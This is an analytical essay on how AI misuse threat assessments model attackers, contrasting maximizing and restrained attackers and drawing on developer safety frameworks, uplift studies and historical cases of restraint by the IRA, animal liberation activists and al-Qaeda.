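# Restrained and maximizing attackers in AI misuse threat assessments

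## What do AI misuse assessments assume about attackers?

An AI misuse threat assessment is a judgement about whether people could use an AI model to do deliberate harm, and how severe that harm could be. AI companies make these assessments before they release a model, and some governments make their own. Most concern attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials, and attacks on computer systems. The person, group or state that might carry out the attack is called the threat actor, or attacker. If a model might enable an attacker to build a mass-casualty weapon that they could not otherwise build, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back.

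Assessors usually assume an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible. But many violent groups deliberately limit their killing, and many other attackers want to disrupt services, trade or public life without anyone being able to confidently blame them. How much this matters for testing AI models depends on how good the evidence for such restraint is and how much an assessment's result changes with the attacker's aim.

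### Capability, intent and opportunity

Analysts who assess threats from people commonly break the judgement into capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what the attacker can do with its skills, money, members and equipment. Intent is what it wants to do. In its risk lexicon, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) ties intent to the particular kinds of attack and target that an adversary wants or plans to pursue. This is narrower than general hostility, since a group can intend to assassinate ministers without intending to poison a city. A writer for the trade publication SecurityWeek uses "opportunity" to mean the openings that a target leaves for an attacker.

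Bomb clearance and counterterrorism both use this scheme. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, a manual from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining for people who clear improvised bombs, arranges the three factors in a triangle around the most likely threat. Analysts at Canada's *Integrated Threat Assessment Centre* combine reporting on intent and capability with opportunity and timing when they recommend the country's terrorism threat level.

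DHS also sets out how the pieces combine. The likelihood of a successful attack is the likelihood that someone attempts it, multiplied by the likelihood that the attempt succeeds:

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

In the lexicon's worked example, there is a 5% chance that someone attempts an attack, a 10% chance that the guards fail to stop it and a 30% chance that the security equipment fails too. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015, or 0.15%. Capability affects both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds, since people seldom attempt what they have no means of doing. Intent mainly affects the chance of an attempt. The lexicon also contains a warning that when an event depends on human choice, its probability may itself depend on its consequences. Unlike an earthquake, an attack can become less likely because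 it would kill too many people.

### What AI evaluations measure

Nearly all the testing that AI companies do bears on capability, and it has a vocabulary of its own.

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can do with an AI model compared with other available tools. Researchers measure it by giving the same tasks to one group with the model and another with only the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial that Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley published in March 2026. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only ordinary search. The law and the danger of spreading harmful knowledge limit how realistic such trials can be, so researchers often substitute similar but harmless laboratory procedures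 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the general point that the size of uplift may depend on what users already know. A result for novices may therefore not carry over to trained biologists.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform or assist tasks that matter for serious harm, and it doesn't require a human attacker to take part. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by virologists with doctorates. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better at this kind of troubleshooting than 94% of the experts.

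An uplift threshold is the level of assistance at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, labels a model "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and adds extra protections to models with that label.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches given capability thresholds. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached a CBRN threshold.

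The evidence used for such decisions is fairly uniform. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer rates the model's biological-weapons risk as "Limited" based on what the model knows, what it can do as an agent, how often it refuses, and how much it helps people in an uplift study. The developer also considers barriers to misuse outside the model and the availability of comparable models, which comes closer to assessing opportunity. None of this is evidence about what an attacker would want. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests knowledge and experimental design against two outcomes from Meta's safety framework: the spread of medium-impact weapons to actors of low and moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled actors. These outcomes distinguish attackers by skill but not by aims.

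Researchers in the field know that a model's capabilities only partly determine the harm it causes. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that *FUSE*, their framework for comparing models' dangerous capabilities, does not measure realized harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which people use the model and any filtering of its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the primary gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends analyzing the threat landscape and impact alongside capability tests. The problem lies in what assessments tend to assume about attackers when they move from capability to risk.

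### Maximizing and restrained attackers

A maximizing attacker prefers more deaths to fewer and is limited only by its ability. A restrained attacker could do more harm but holds back because the extra harm would defeat its aims or break its rules. It may still kill many people. For example, a movement that shoots police officers every month is restrained if it calls off any operation likely to kill bystanders because it depends on the bystanders' neighbours for money and shelter.

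An attacker may have no record of mass killing because it is restrained, incapable, deterred or uninterested, so the record alone does not show restraint. An incapable group would kill thousands if it could. A deterred group wants the deaths and has the means, but expects capture or retaliation. A gang that extorts companies by locking their files may be uninterested, having never considered mass killing or adopted a rule against it.

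These groups would respond differently if an AI model made a mass-casualty weapon much easier to build. The incapable group might now be able to build one, and capability tests exist to catch this kind of attacker. The deterred group may go ahead once it believes that nobody will trace the attack. The extortion gang has no use for the weapon, but it could still kill people through carelessness or sell what it has to someone else. The restrained movement will leave the weapon alone only as long as its reasons for restraint hold.

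Restraint is hardest to distinguish from deterrence. A group that fears losing its supporters and a group that fears an air strike are both responding to the expected consequences of an attack. A workable test is to imagine that the enemy could never strike back. A deterred group would lose its reason for holding back, but a restrained group would still have one, because the deaths themselves would drive away its supporters, end its sponsor's funding, or break its members' vows.

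### How developers describe the attacker

Zhang, who wrote the paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University, surveyed the frontier safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. From each framework Zhang copied out every description of a threat actor in connection with CBRN or offensive cyber misuse. Eight of the twelve developers describe an attacker for at least one of the two. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe none. Sorted by what they specify, the descriptions look like this:

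| What the description specifies | Examples of developers' wording |
|---|---|
| Skill or education | Amazon: "a non-subject matter expert"; Anthropic: "basic technical backgrounds"; Microsoft: "PhD level education in related fields" |
| Resources | Google DeepMind: "low to medium resourced actors"; Meta: "A group with extensive resources" |
| Team size | Anthropic: "individual users and relatively small teams"; Meta: "Small cells" |
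| Time and money | Magic: three months and $1 million of computing |
| Category of actor | OpenAI: "terrorists" and "professional hackers"; Google DeepMind: "well-resourced state actors" |
| What the attacker wants | No description |

A few of the words used for attackers suggest an aim but don't specify one. Magic writes of a "malicious" actor and G42 of a "determined" one, while Meta wants to model adversaries who are "competent, incentivized". A malicious or determined attacker could want five deaths or five million. Magic names critical infrastructure as something its attacker might break, but that is the harm the company fears, and it doesn't give the attacker's reason for causing it. "Terrorists" is even less specific, since it covers both a movement that spares bystanders and a sect that hopes to end the world.

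The survey covers only published policies, and companies may keep fuller threat models private. The policies it covers can also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing the framework Zhang had quoted.

Zhang's own complaint about the policies is vagueness. Developers say they want realistic tests, but a test can only be realistic relative to some particular attacker, and few policies explain what makes an actor "expert" or "well-resourced". Two laboratories can seem to measure the same risk while starting from different attackers. The proposed remedy is a form with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers:

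- Technical sophistication with AI runs from prompting a consumer chatbot to redefining what is possible with the technology.
- Prior domain knowledge runs from none to intuitive mastery.
- Organizational capacity runs from a single person or tiny cluster to an institution of a hundred or more.
- Operational infrastructure runs from publicly available resources to large permanent facilities.
- Financial capacity runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
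- Time horizon runs from under a day to more than six months.

An assessor builds an attacker's profile by picking a tier in each of six rows, none of which covers the attacker's aims. This is a little surprising, because Zhang's introduction praises the cybersecurity tradition for seeking to understand attackers' "strategies, objectives, and constraints". Zhang never explains why the taxonomy leaves out objectives. The closest thing to a reason is in the method, which requires the designer of a taxonomy to choose a single governing characteristic before choosing any attributes. Zhang chooses "capacities" that would help an adversary cause harm with AI, which rules out aims as attributes because they are not capacities.

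Zhang describes the attackers' motives in two worked examples but leaves them out of the profiles. One example is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who is ideologically committed and works alone. The other is a criminal group of five people who want money. Zhang even uses motive to set a tier, giving the criminals a short time horizon because they want a quick payoff. Yet if the same five people, with the same skills and budget and the same few days to act, wanted to kill as many strangers as possible, their profile would be identical.

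The missing row would be easy to add. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about attackers who tamper with AI models themselves, includes a table of threat actors with columns for motivation and the consequences if caught. For terrorists, it lists the motivation as advancing a political agenda or gaining military advantage, and the consequences as military retaliation and prosecution. These entries are short but specific enough for a reader to dispute. The gap in Zhang's form matters more than it would in most student projects, because Zhang proposes that every developer fill in all six rows and that outside auditors check the result. An auditor could then certify a description of the attacker as complete even if it left out what the attacker was trying to do.

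### What fills the gap

An assessment that doesn't state the attacker's aim still assumes one, because nobody can write a test task without deciding what the imagined attacker is trying to achieve. In CBRN assessments, that aim comes from the scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts AI risks along seven dimensions, one of which is intent, classed only as intentional or unintentional. It describes the CBRN risk as a pathway that begins with a capable model, passes through the release of an agent and ends in "mass injury and loss of lives". The only basis for assuming that the attacker wants mass death is that the pathway ends there. Chin's definition of catastrophe also covers severe disruption of the social and political order, but the CBRN pathway includes only casualties.

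The assessment has now assumed a maximizing attacker without arguing for one. This can still happen when the method includes intent. The Government of Canada includes intent in its threat level, yet in a passage on likely targets, the same official page states that violent extremists aim "to inflict as much damage as possible". Some do, but the page gives no evidence that this is true of violent extremists in general.

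Developers still have good reasons to test what a model would do for the worst attacker. They cannot know strangers' intentions, one maximizing attacker with a working weapon would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) after publishing them. But the results are not an estimate of risk, because a capability test mainly informs the second term in the DHS formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Assessors still have to estimate the first term, the chance that someone makes an attempt.

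With the DHS figures, a model that doubled the chance of success from 3% to 6% would add 0.15 percentage points of risk, given a 5% chance of an attempt. If a closer look showed that the people expected to make nine in ten of those attempts do not want this kind of attack, the chance of an attempt would be 0.5% and the model would add a tenth as much risk, even though its capability test result would be the same.

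Assuming that attackers want to do as much harm as possible can also make a model look safer than it is. An attacker who wants to shut down a port for a week without killing anyone or being blamed needs different help from one who wants to start an epidemic. If every test task is based on the epidemic scenario, a model could greatly help the first attacker and still pass.

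## Why do violent groups limit the harm they do?

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, told a meeting at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). He was trying to work out whether terrorists would ever use nuclear weapons. Most of the debate at the time was about whether a group could build a bomb if it had the material. Jenkins had no expertise in bomb design, as he recalled in The Washington Times (2007), so he looked at motives instead. He noticed that the terrorists of the 1970s were not doing all the harm they already could.

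In a speech titled *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) expanded on an argument he had made two years earlier. Terrorists relied on submachine guns and dynamite and had not used even these to the full, so it was unclear what they would gain from a weapon that killed thousands. He thought the main attraction was the word "nuclear", which frightens people whatever comes after it, so a convincing hoax could bring a group much of the attention that a bomb would. He suggested that terrorists might not have used chemical or biological weapons for the same reason, that they wanted attention more than deaths, and because of the technical difficulty.

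A nuclear bomb would also be hard to turn into political gains. No government would agree to dissolve itself, and a group that wanted a lasting change of policy would have to keep up its threat for years without being discovered or betrayed. If the group demanded a homeland and got one, the people living there would be exposed to retaliation.

*The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1979) listed the ways mass killing would harm the group responsible. It would revolt the people the group claimed to represent, the public would approve a massive crackdown, and members who thought the attack unwise might betray the rest. Jenkins added that the groups with enough money, expertise and discipline for such an operation were also the most likely to consider these risks. In the 1977 speech, he had put deranged individuals at the other extreme, as the people most willing to use a nuclear weapon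 and least able to get one. They would become a serious danger only after a leap in their own abilities or "an environmental change that made the task much easier", which is close to what AI developers now fear from uplift.

Jenkins called his explanation speculation and himself a "prudent agnostic". He still wanted heavy security around nuclear material because the consequences of being wrong were so serious. He also saw that a constraint might cover less than it seemed to. In 1978, an apparently deliberate fire in an Iranian theatre killed more than 400 people, and no group claimed responsibility. Jenkins thought this suggested that groups still felt unable to take credit for mass murder. That constraint is much weaker than an unwillingness to commit mass murder, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who is happy to stay anonymous.

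### Five kinds of internal brake

Jenkins inferred motives mostly from what terrorists had and had not done. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2018), in *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, looked for evidence of members of violent groups arguing for restraint. They call the practices these members use to limit their own violence "internal brakes".

The researchers looked for brakes on violence in three movements, chosen to differ as much as possible in ideology and in how much violence they used: the British and international jihadi scene up to 2016, the British extreme right in the 1990s, and the British animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. The material included letters from inside al-Qaeda, court transcripts of private online chats, activists' memoirs and a few interviews. The researchers marked each instance in which members warned against escalation,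 tried to stop it once it was under way, or criticized or punished it afterwards. They sorted these instances into types and checked the types against the cases and the existing literature, going through fifteen versions. The final version had five "logics", or kinds of reason a brake can rely on.

Strategic logic concerns which tactics work. In the 1990s many on the British extreme right came to believe they could not beat their anti-fascist opponents in street fights. When the British National Party won a council seat in 1993, its leaders cited the win to argue for elections over violence, although their hopes of winning more seats were unrealistic.

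Moral logic concerns whether violence is right, and against whom. One far-right activist who took part in an attack on a group of women later wrote that regret and shame had helped drive him out of the movement. But people easily make exceptions to moral rules. Some animal liberation activists who rejected violence in principle still justified destroying property and intimidating people by citing a higher duty to save animals from imminent death.

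Ego maintenance, as the researchers call it, concerns how members see themselves. Some American white nationalists balked at mass-casualty attacks partly because they saw themselves as normal people and considered such attacks "sociopathic". A self-image like this can lead members to reject an attack without any debate about ethics or tactics. It didn't make these people peaceful, since interviews with former activists also showed a preference for violence against individuals.

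A group's definition of its enemy can also limit its violence. Some on the British extreme right distinguished left-wing militants from people who only sold left-wing newspapers, and a few had a moral crisis after attacking the sellers. Both the extreme right and its anti-fascist opponents claimed to stand for the working class, so neither side could easily widen its attacks beyond the other's militants.

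Organizational logic covers the way a group is built and run. The British National Party (BNP) set up a gang called Combat 18 to defend it against anti-fascists, but the gang's violence damaged the party's reputation and weakened its leaders' control, which gave them a reason to oppose escalation. Combat 18 spent more and more of its energy on internal feuds, which ended with members murdering one of their own and the group collapsing.

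For a threat assessment, restraint means choosing to do less harm than one could, and some of these brakes don't involve that choice. Combat 18's feuds made it less able to attack outsiders, but it had not decided to spare them. The typology also counts failure to invest in more violent capabilities as an organizational brake, but a group that never got round to acquiring them is incapable rather than restrained.

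The mix of brakes varied across the three movements. Moral rules and worries about losing public support came up most often in the jihadi material, strategic arguments were more common than moral ones on the extreme right, and animal liberation activists appealed far more than the others to their own self-image. Some of this variation probably reflects which documents were studied. *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019), the full report on the project, notes that much of its jihadi evidence consists of senior leaders' messages about how to steer the movement, which naturally discuss strategy a lot.

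The typology also comes with a warning against using it as a checklist. It describes the brakes but does not measure how well each one works. A group whose members constantly urge caution may be safely restrained, or it may contain a faction pushing hard for more violence.

### Whom a group depends on

A political explanation for restraint is that most violent groups cannot survive alone. They need recruits, money, places to hide and neighbours who don't call the police. Representatives of the Real IRA, an Irish republican group, told an interviewer in 2003 that "No guerilla can exist without a support base." Such groups therefore have to protect their legitimacy, meaning the acceptance of their violence by their supporters, sponsors or the public they claim to represent.

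Drawing on the political scientist Jessica Stanton, Busher and colleagues expect the fear of losing support to restrain a group most when it hopes to win over the people who now support its enemy, since attacking them would kill its own potential supporters. The argument also implies that a group loses nothing politically by attacking a population if it wants nothing from those people and its supporters don't care what happens to them.

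Allies and sponsors can set limits too. In 1980 the African National Congress, which was fighting white rule in South Africa, committed itself to the Geneva rules on irregular warfare while it was looking for allies abroad. In Britain, the pacifist Peace News Collective stopped letting the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) use its postal address because it objected to the group's growing support for intimidation and violence. These limits bind only a group that wants what the ally offers. The researchers found hardly any examples of such limits in their jihadi and far-right material.

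Fear of retaliation is harder to classify. British hunt saboteurs, who disrupt fox hunts, often fought with hunt supporters. When a saboteur, Mike Hill, died at a hunt in 1991, activists raided the house of the driver of the vehicle Hill had fallen from, and the police made many arrests. When another saboteur, Tom Worby, died in 1993, some activists again wanted revenge, but nobody retaliated after local saboteurs asked for calm because they would have to live with the consequences.

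If these activists held back only because they feared the response, they were deterred rather than restrained. Busher and Bjørgo (2020), in *Restraint in Terrorist Groups and Radical Milieus*, also count fear of the police as deterrence, but they say restraint emerges once militants have made the danger part of their own understanding of what is too risky or counterproductive and have adapted their plans. That distinction makes sense for studying how groups reach decisions, but it is less useful for predicting what a group would do with a new weapon, because militants' beliefs about risk can change as soon as the risk does.

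The hope of negotiating can restrain a group as long as talks seem worthwhile. The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland's Troubles, called several ceasefires that let its leaders negotiate with the British government or its intermediaries, and it generally stopped attacking the security forces during them. But after the 1994 ceasefire, paramilitary-style attacks on known criminals and suspected informers rose markedly. In Busher and Bjørgo's collection, the criminologist John Morrison argues that this local violence helped the organization keep control of its own neighbourhoods while it refrained from attacks elsewhere.

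All of this assumes that leaders who want restraint can enforce it. Busher and colleagues expect most of the organizational brakes to work worst in groups with what the political scientists Max Abrahms and Philip Potter call "leadership deficits", and in movements that adopt leaderless resistance. This is plausible, but restraint doesn't always require central command. The Animal Liberation Front had little control over its cells, and they still mostly kept to shared limits.

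### The Provisional IRA and the Real IRA

The Provisional IRA's training manual, the Green Book, explains why volunteers were not to shoot British soldiers when the troops first arrived in Northern Ireland in 1969. The IRA's own community would not have accepted it. That changed after the army imposed a curfew on the Falls area of Belfast, when, according to the manual, "all Brits were to the people acceptable targets".

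Other exemptions lasted longer. In its manual, the IRA accused the Social Democratic and Labour Party, a moderate nationalist party, of collaborating with the enemy, but ruled out attacks on it because it represented the same community as the IRA. A standing order banned aggressive military action in the Republic of Ireland, so volunteers were not supposed to target the Irish police, though they killed several officers during robberies, kidnappings and other operations. Police in Northern Ireland also investigated the IRA but had no such protection.

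The Green Book assumes that volunteers will sometimes break these limits and accepts that some operations will reduce support for the group. It advises volunteers to justify such operations and to have a relatively unaffected area to fall back on. The limits were therefore not absolute, and leaders could accept a loss of public support if the operation seemed worth it and the organization would survive.

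The IRA made the same calculation when it ended its short-lived use of "proxy bombs", in which it forced people to deliver bombs to targets. Mia Bloom and John Horgan, whose study Morrison cites, concluded that dropping the tactic meant the group had become more sensitive about civilian targets, not that it was turning away from extreme violence.

The Provisional IRA aimed its large bombs in the City of London in the early 1990s and in Manchester in 1996 mainly at buildings and business, and it telephoned warnings beforehand. People still died in the City, and the Manchester bomb injured many others. A warning prevents casualties only if the call is accurate and the police clear the right streets in time.

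In the summer of 1998, two of the Real IRA's bomb warnings failed to prevent casualties. The group had split from the Provisionals in 1997 and wanted to destroy the peace process. One Saturday afternoon its members left a car bomb in the town of Banbridge and gave about 20 minutes' warning. That was too little time to clear the town centre, and the explosion injured 35 people and did an estimated £4 million of damage. Two weeks later they bombed Omagh. The callers gave the wrong location and the wrong time, and the police unknowingly moved people towards the bomb. It killed 29 people, including a woman pregnant with twins, and wounded hundreds, making it the deadliest single attack of the Troubles.

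Omagh was a mainly Catholic and nationalist town, so the Real IRA had killed people from the community it claimed to fight for. The British and Irish governments rushed through harsh new laws. Recruits stopped coming and supporters left. Leading members of the Provisional IRA visited the homes of about 60 Real IRA members and associates to threaten them. "We knew we were in a deep hole," one member of the Real IRA's ruling council said later. Some of his colleagues wanted to keep bombing, but the group suspended its operations three days after the attack and declared a full ceasefire in September.

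The Real IRA used the ceasefire to regroup and bring in weapons from the Balkans. When it resumed its campaign in 2000, it first focused on symbolic and strategic sites in England, including the MI6 headquarters and the BBC's Television Centre. Its leaders were reluctant to approve attacks in Northern Ireland, where civilian deaths would hurt them most. When it did attack there, it mainly targeted representatives of the state, such as the police. It also bombed railway lines and firebombed shops, but it never carried out another attack as deadly as the Omagh bombing.

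It is unclear how much of this was restraint. As Morrison points out, the successful bombings in England and large finds of explosives are good evidence that the group could still have carried out another attack on that scale. But police arrests, informers and a bitter internal split were weakening the group during the same years, and he attributes the drop in its violence partly to them. His evidence for the leaders' thinking comes from their public statements, a few media interviews, and his own interviews with one founding member and the head of the group's political wing. All of these people had reasons to look more careful than they were. Ten years after Omagh, for example, a spokesperson still claimed that the group had played only a minimal part in the bombing.

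The group also continued to kill people it considered legitimate targets. It murdered two British soldiers in 2009, and both it and its successor, the New IRA, attacked police officers, prison officers and alleged drug dealers. In 2008 its representative said that politicians from Sinn Féin, the republican party that had accepted the peace, were as much British ministers as those in London. The group refrained from killing the Sinn Féin politicians because of the likely effect on public support, and kept that decision under review.

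### Animal liberation and environmental sabotage

Animal liberation activists set a much lower limit on harm. The Animal Liberation Front's guidelines require activists to take "all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or nonhuman". Arsonists usually timed fires for when buildings would be empty and checked for people and animals first, and activists report calling off attacks that looked too dangerous. The movement's activists in Britain killed nobody in more than 40 years. One study of lethal force found that two animal-rights and environmental organizations, both among the fifty most active terrorist groups in its database, had also killed nobody.

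Busher and colleagues think the movement's limited harm was partly due to luck. A fringe of the movement used explosives and letter bombs. In 1990 a bomb under a scientist's car in Bristol reportedly injured a baby in a passing pushchair, and in 1994 a letter bomb exploded in the hands of a secretary at a shipping company. Some of these attackers openly said they wanted to hurt people. Others in the movement, including some in the ALF, condemned such attacks, often because a bomb might injure someone who had nothing to do with animal experiments.

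The animal liberation movement punished at least one breach of its rules. One night in 1995, somebody attacked a pub with an incendiary device because two exporters of live animals drank there. The landlord's family was in the flat upstairs. The Animal Liberation Front's supporters' group, which normally helped activists facing trial, withheld its money. No similar attack followed. It's impossible to know whether the lost money or the general disapproval mattered more, but the case shows how a movement without a chain of command can still enforce a limit.

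Many activists stayed within the rule against violence by defining violence narrowly, as physical harm to people and animals, so the rule did not cover property damage or intimidation. The Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty campaign, which ran from 1999 to 2014, tried to close an animal-testing company by pressuring everyone who did business with it. Activists set fire to cars in people's driveways, threw bricks through their windows, spread false rumours about them and threatened their children. In 2001 attackers beat the company's chief executive with a pick-axe handle outside his home, but such assaults were rare and the campaign's spokesperson condemned this one.

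The campaign stopped short of killing, even when the police made ordinary protest harder. Rune Ellefsen and Joel Busher, in Busher and Bjørgo's collection, argue that in the early years it didn't need to go further. More than 250 companies cut their ties with the testing firm over the life of the campaign, and by early 2001 the firm was close to bankruptcy. One activist recalled that ten people disrupted a reception for investors, and the next day he read in the newspaper that the company holding it had pulled out. Activists also believed that they needed their lawful public campaign as much as the secret one, and a killing would have endangered it.

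Success can't fully explain the restraint, because the restraint continued after the success ended. By 2014 the campaign had failed and most of its organizers had been to court or prison. A few had wanted to go fully underground, but most of those still active tried to win over the public, partly because they were exhausted and afraid of prison, and partly because they had concluded that they couldn't succeed without public support.

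Activists disagreed about whether their limits were a matter of principle. Ronnie Lee, who founded the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), once said that its reasons for not killing any of its enemies were tactical rather than principled. Other members would have been horrified by the idea of killing anyone. These two kinds of activist would behave differently only if killing began to look effective, so an outsider could not tell from their past attacks which kind they were.

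### Al-Qaeda's leaders and the people they wanted spared

The leaders of al-Qaeda, who organized the attacks of September 11, 2001, also spent years telling other jihadists to kill fewer people. Most of their complaints were about the killing of Muslims.

In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of its branch in Iraq, who was massacring Shia Muslims. Al-Zawahiri told him that popular support was the militants' "strongest weapon" and that he should avoid actions the public would not understand or approve. Another commander, known as Atiyatullah al-Libi, reminded al-Zarqawi of Algeria in the mid-1990s. He wrote that the Islamists there had been close to taking power but "destroyed themselves with their own hands" by alienating the population with their cruelty.

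In November 2005, al-Zarqawi's bombers attacked hotels in Amman, Jordan. Most of the dead were Muslims, and many had been attending a wedding. Crowds shouted for al-Zarqawi to burn in hell, and Jordan adopted much tougher counterterrorism policies. Al-Libi urged al-Zarqawi to stop such attacks. According to Busher and colleagues, al-Libi was worried about the damage to the movement and expressed no moral outrage.

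Al-Qaeda's leaders sometimes gave moral reasons for restraint. In guidelines published in 2013, al-Zawahiri wrote that militants must not kill people merely for belonging to another sect or religion, and could attack only those who were "engaged in the fight". Osama bin Laden objected in private to the attempted car bombing of New York's Times Square in 2010, because the bomber had become an American citizen and sworn an oath of allegiance to the United States. Bin Laden thought it wrong to break the oath, but he did not object to bombing a crowd.

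Al-Zawahiri's phrase "engaged in the fight" could also cover many people. Al-Qaeda's leaders had stretched it to include Western taxpayers, since taxes paid for Western armies, and used this to justify indiscriminate attacks on Western cities. Bin Laden did want militants to spare Westerners who had expressed sympathy for al-Qaeda's cause, and in 2004 he pointed out that the group had not attacked Sweden. He did not extend this exemption to Americans in general. In 2010 he compared the group's enemies to a tree with the United States as its trunk, and told a deputy to keep sawing at the trunk even if he had a chance to cut off the British branch. This was a way to concentrate the violence, and Busher and colleagues themselves doubt that it counts as a limit.

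Al-Qaeda's guidance therefore gives an AI developer little reason to expect restraint in an attack on an American city. The same leader could be a restrained attacker in Baghdad and a maximizing one in New York, so an assessor who classified al-Qaeda as only one or the other would misjudge the threat to one of the two cities.

The British group al-Muhajiroun celebrated the September 11 attacks and supported violence abroad, but told its followers that a "covenant of security" forbade Muslims living under the British state's protection from attacking Britain. The group gave religious arguments for the covenant, which also kept its leaders out of prison. The group's founder began to abandon the covenant in early 2005 as the authorities put more pressure on him.

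Al-Qaeda's leaders could not make al-Zarqawi obey, and his organization later grew into Islamic State. Its brutality disgusted even some of the people the group hoped to inspire. In a private chat, young people in Britain who were planning an attack in London complained that Islamic State's beheadings went against the Prophet's example, and that it wasn't normal to parade the heads or have children hold them.

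## How can deliberate restraint be told apart from failure?

The Provisional IRA, al-Qaeda and the animal liberation movement left manuals, letters and memoirs in which members argued for limits on their own violence. Many violent groups leave no such documents, so an analyst has to work from a list of attacks and the death toll of each. A low death toll may mean that the attackers chose to limit deaths, that they bungled the attack, or that the police stopped them.

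Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, needed to know how often a lone attacker who could make a virus in a laboratory would also overcome practical obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding the police. No direct record exists, so he looked for comparisons, including one from the Global Terrorism Database, the University of Maryland's catalogue of attacks since 1970. About 25% of some 21,500 attacks in Europe killed at least one person, as did about 11% of some 3,000 in the United States.

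Righetti observes that these figures suggest fairly poor planning if most attackers were trying to kill. He still expects a would-be bioterrorist to do better, because police may be more likely to notice someone acquiring explosives than someone acquiring common biological equipment. Some of the failures may also have been technical, and he estimates the chance of technical failure separately. He therefore treats 10–30% as a rough lower bound on the chance of overcoming the practical obstacles.

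### What a low death toll leaves open

A lot depends on that "if". Let q be the share of attackers who mean to kill someone, s the chance that such an attacker succeeds, and a the chance that any other attacker kills someone by accident. The share of attacks that kill, d, is then:

d = q × s + (1 − q) × a

The database supplies d but not q. If accidental deaths are rare enough to ignore, s is d divided by q:

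| Share of attackers who mean to kill | Chance that they kill someone, Europe | Chance that they kill someone, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 22% |
| 25% | 100% | 44% |

In the top row, most attackers are incompetent, while in the bottom row the same record comes from a fairly competent minority and a majority who never tried to kill anyone. Accidental killings narrow this difference slightly. If half of the American attackers don't mean to kill, but 5% of that half do so by accident, the other half succeed 17% of the time instead of 22%.

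Widespread restraint would therefore make Righetti's lower bound more likely to hold. It would also mean that the attackers who do want to kill are more competent than the raw figures suggest. Righetti doesn't make this argument. He does write elsewhere that most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, but most of them could still be trying to kill somebody.

Leaving out foiled plots has the opposite effect. According to the *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) from START, which runs the database, an attack counts only once the attackers are "out the door" and on their way, so someone arrested while buying supplies doesn't appear. This omission is large because most attempts fail or are foiled, as Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) notes. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) call this loss "plot attrition" and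 argue that it makes completed attacks an imperfect measure of terrorist activity. The omission also weakens the case for a lower bound, since Righetti's estimate is supposed to include the chance of avoiding the police.

Faulty weapons probably don't account for most of the attacks without deaths. The New York Times' *How Many Die in a Typical Terror Attack?* (2016) reports that more than half of 140,000 attacks worldwide killed nobody. *Global Terrorism 1970–2017*, an unsigned online analysis of a later version of the data, counts 88.9% of attacks as successful. It describes success as achieving the attacker's objective, but the database uses a narrower rule, under which a bomb that fails to explode is a failure whatever the bomber hoped to achieve. If both shares hold for the same attacks, at least about four in ten attacks succeeded in this limited sense and killed nobody.

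Some of those attackers may have wanted deaths and put the bomb in the wrong place. Others may have burned down an empty office at night, which the database also counts because it includes violence against property. Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths* reported that only 1% of attacks in an early version of the database killed 25 people or more. We can't tell from death counts how many of the other attackers wanted to kill that many.

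### Warnings before bombings

A telephone warning is much better evidence of what the attacker wanted. The Provisional IRA left a truck bomb in the centre of Manchester in 1996, when 75,000 to 80,000 people were there, and gave about ninety minutes' notice. The explosion did roughly £1 billion of damage but killed nobody. The bomb worked, so incompetence can't explain why nobody died. The police cleared the streets in time, but they knew where to look only because the bombers had told them.

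Brown (2015), in *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead*, a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, set out to explain why some groups give such warnings and others don't. The theory weighs three quantities. X is the political cost to the group of killing civilians. G is the cost that the warning imposes on the government, which has to send police and close down streets. D1 − D2 is the damage the group gives up by warning, partly because the police might find the bomb in time. Roughly, a warning is worthwhile when:

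X + G > D1 − D2

A group might warn before a bombing because it wants disruption, even if it cares little about the deaths. Brown found that the IRA and the Basque separatist group ETA mainly wanted to spare civilians, but both also used warnings to force evacuations of commercial areas and to set up ambushes to kill the police officers who responded.

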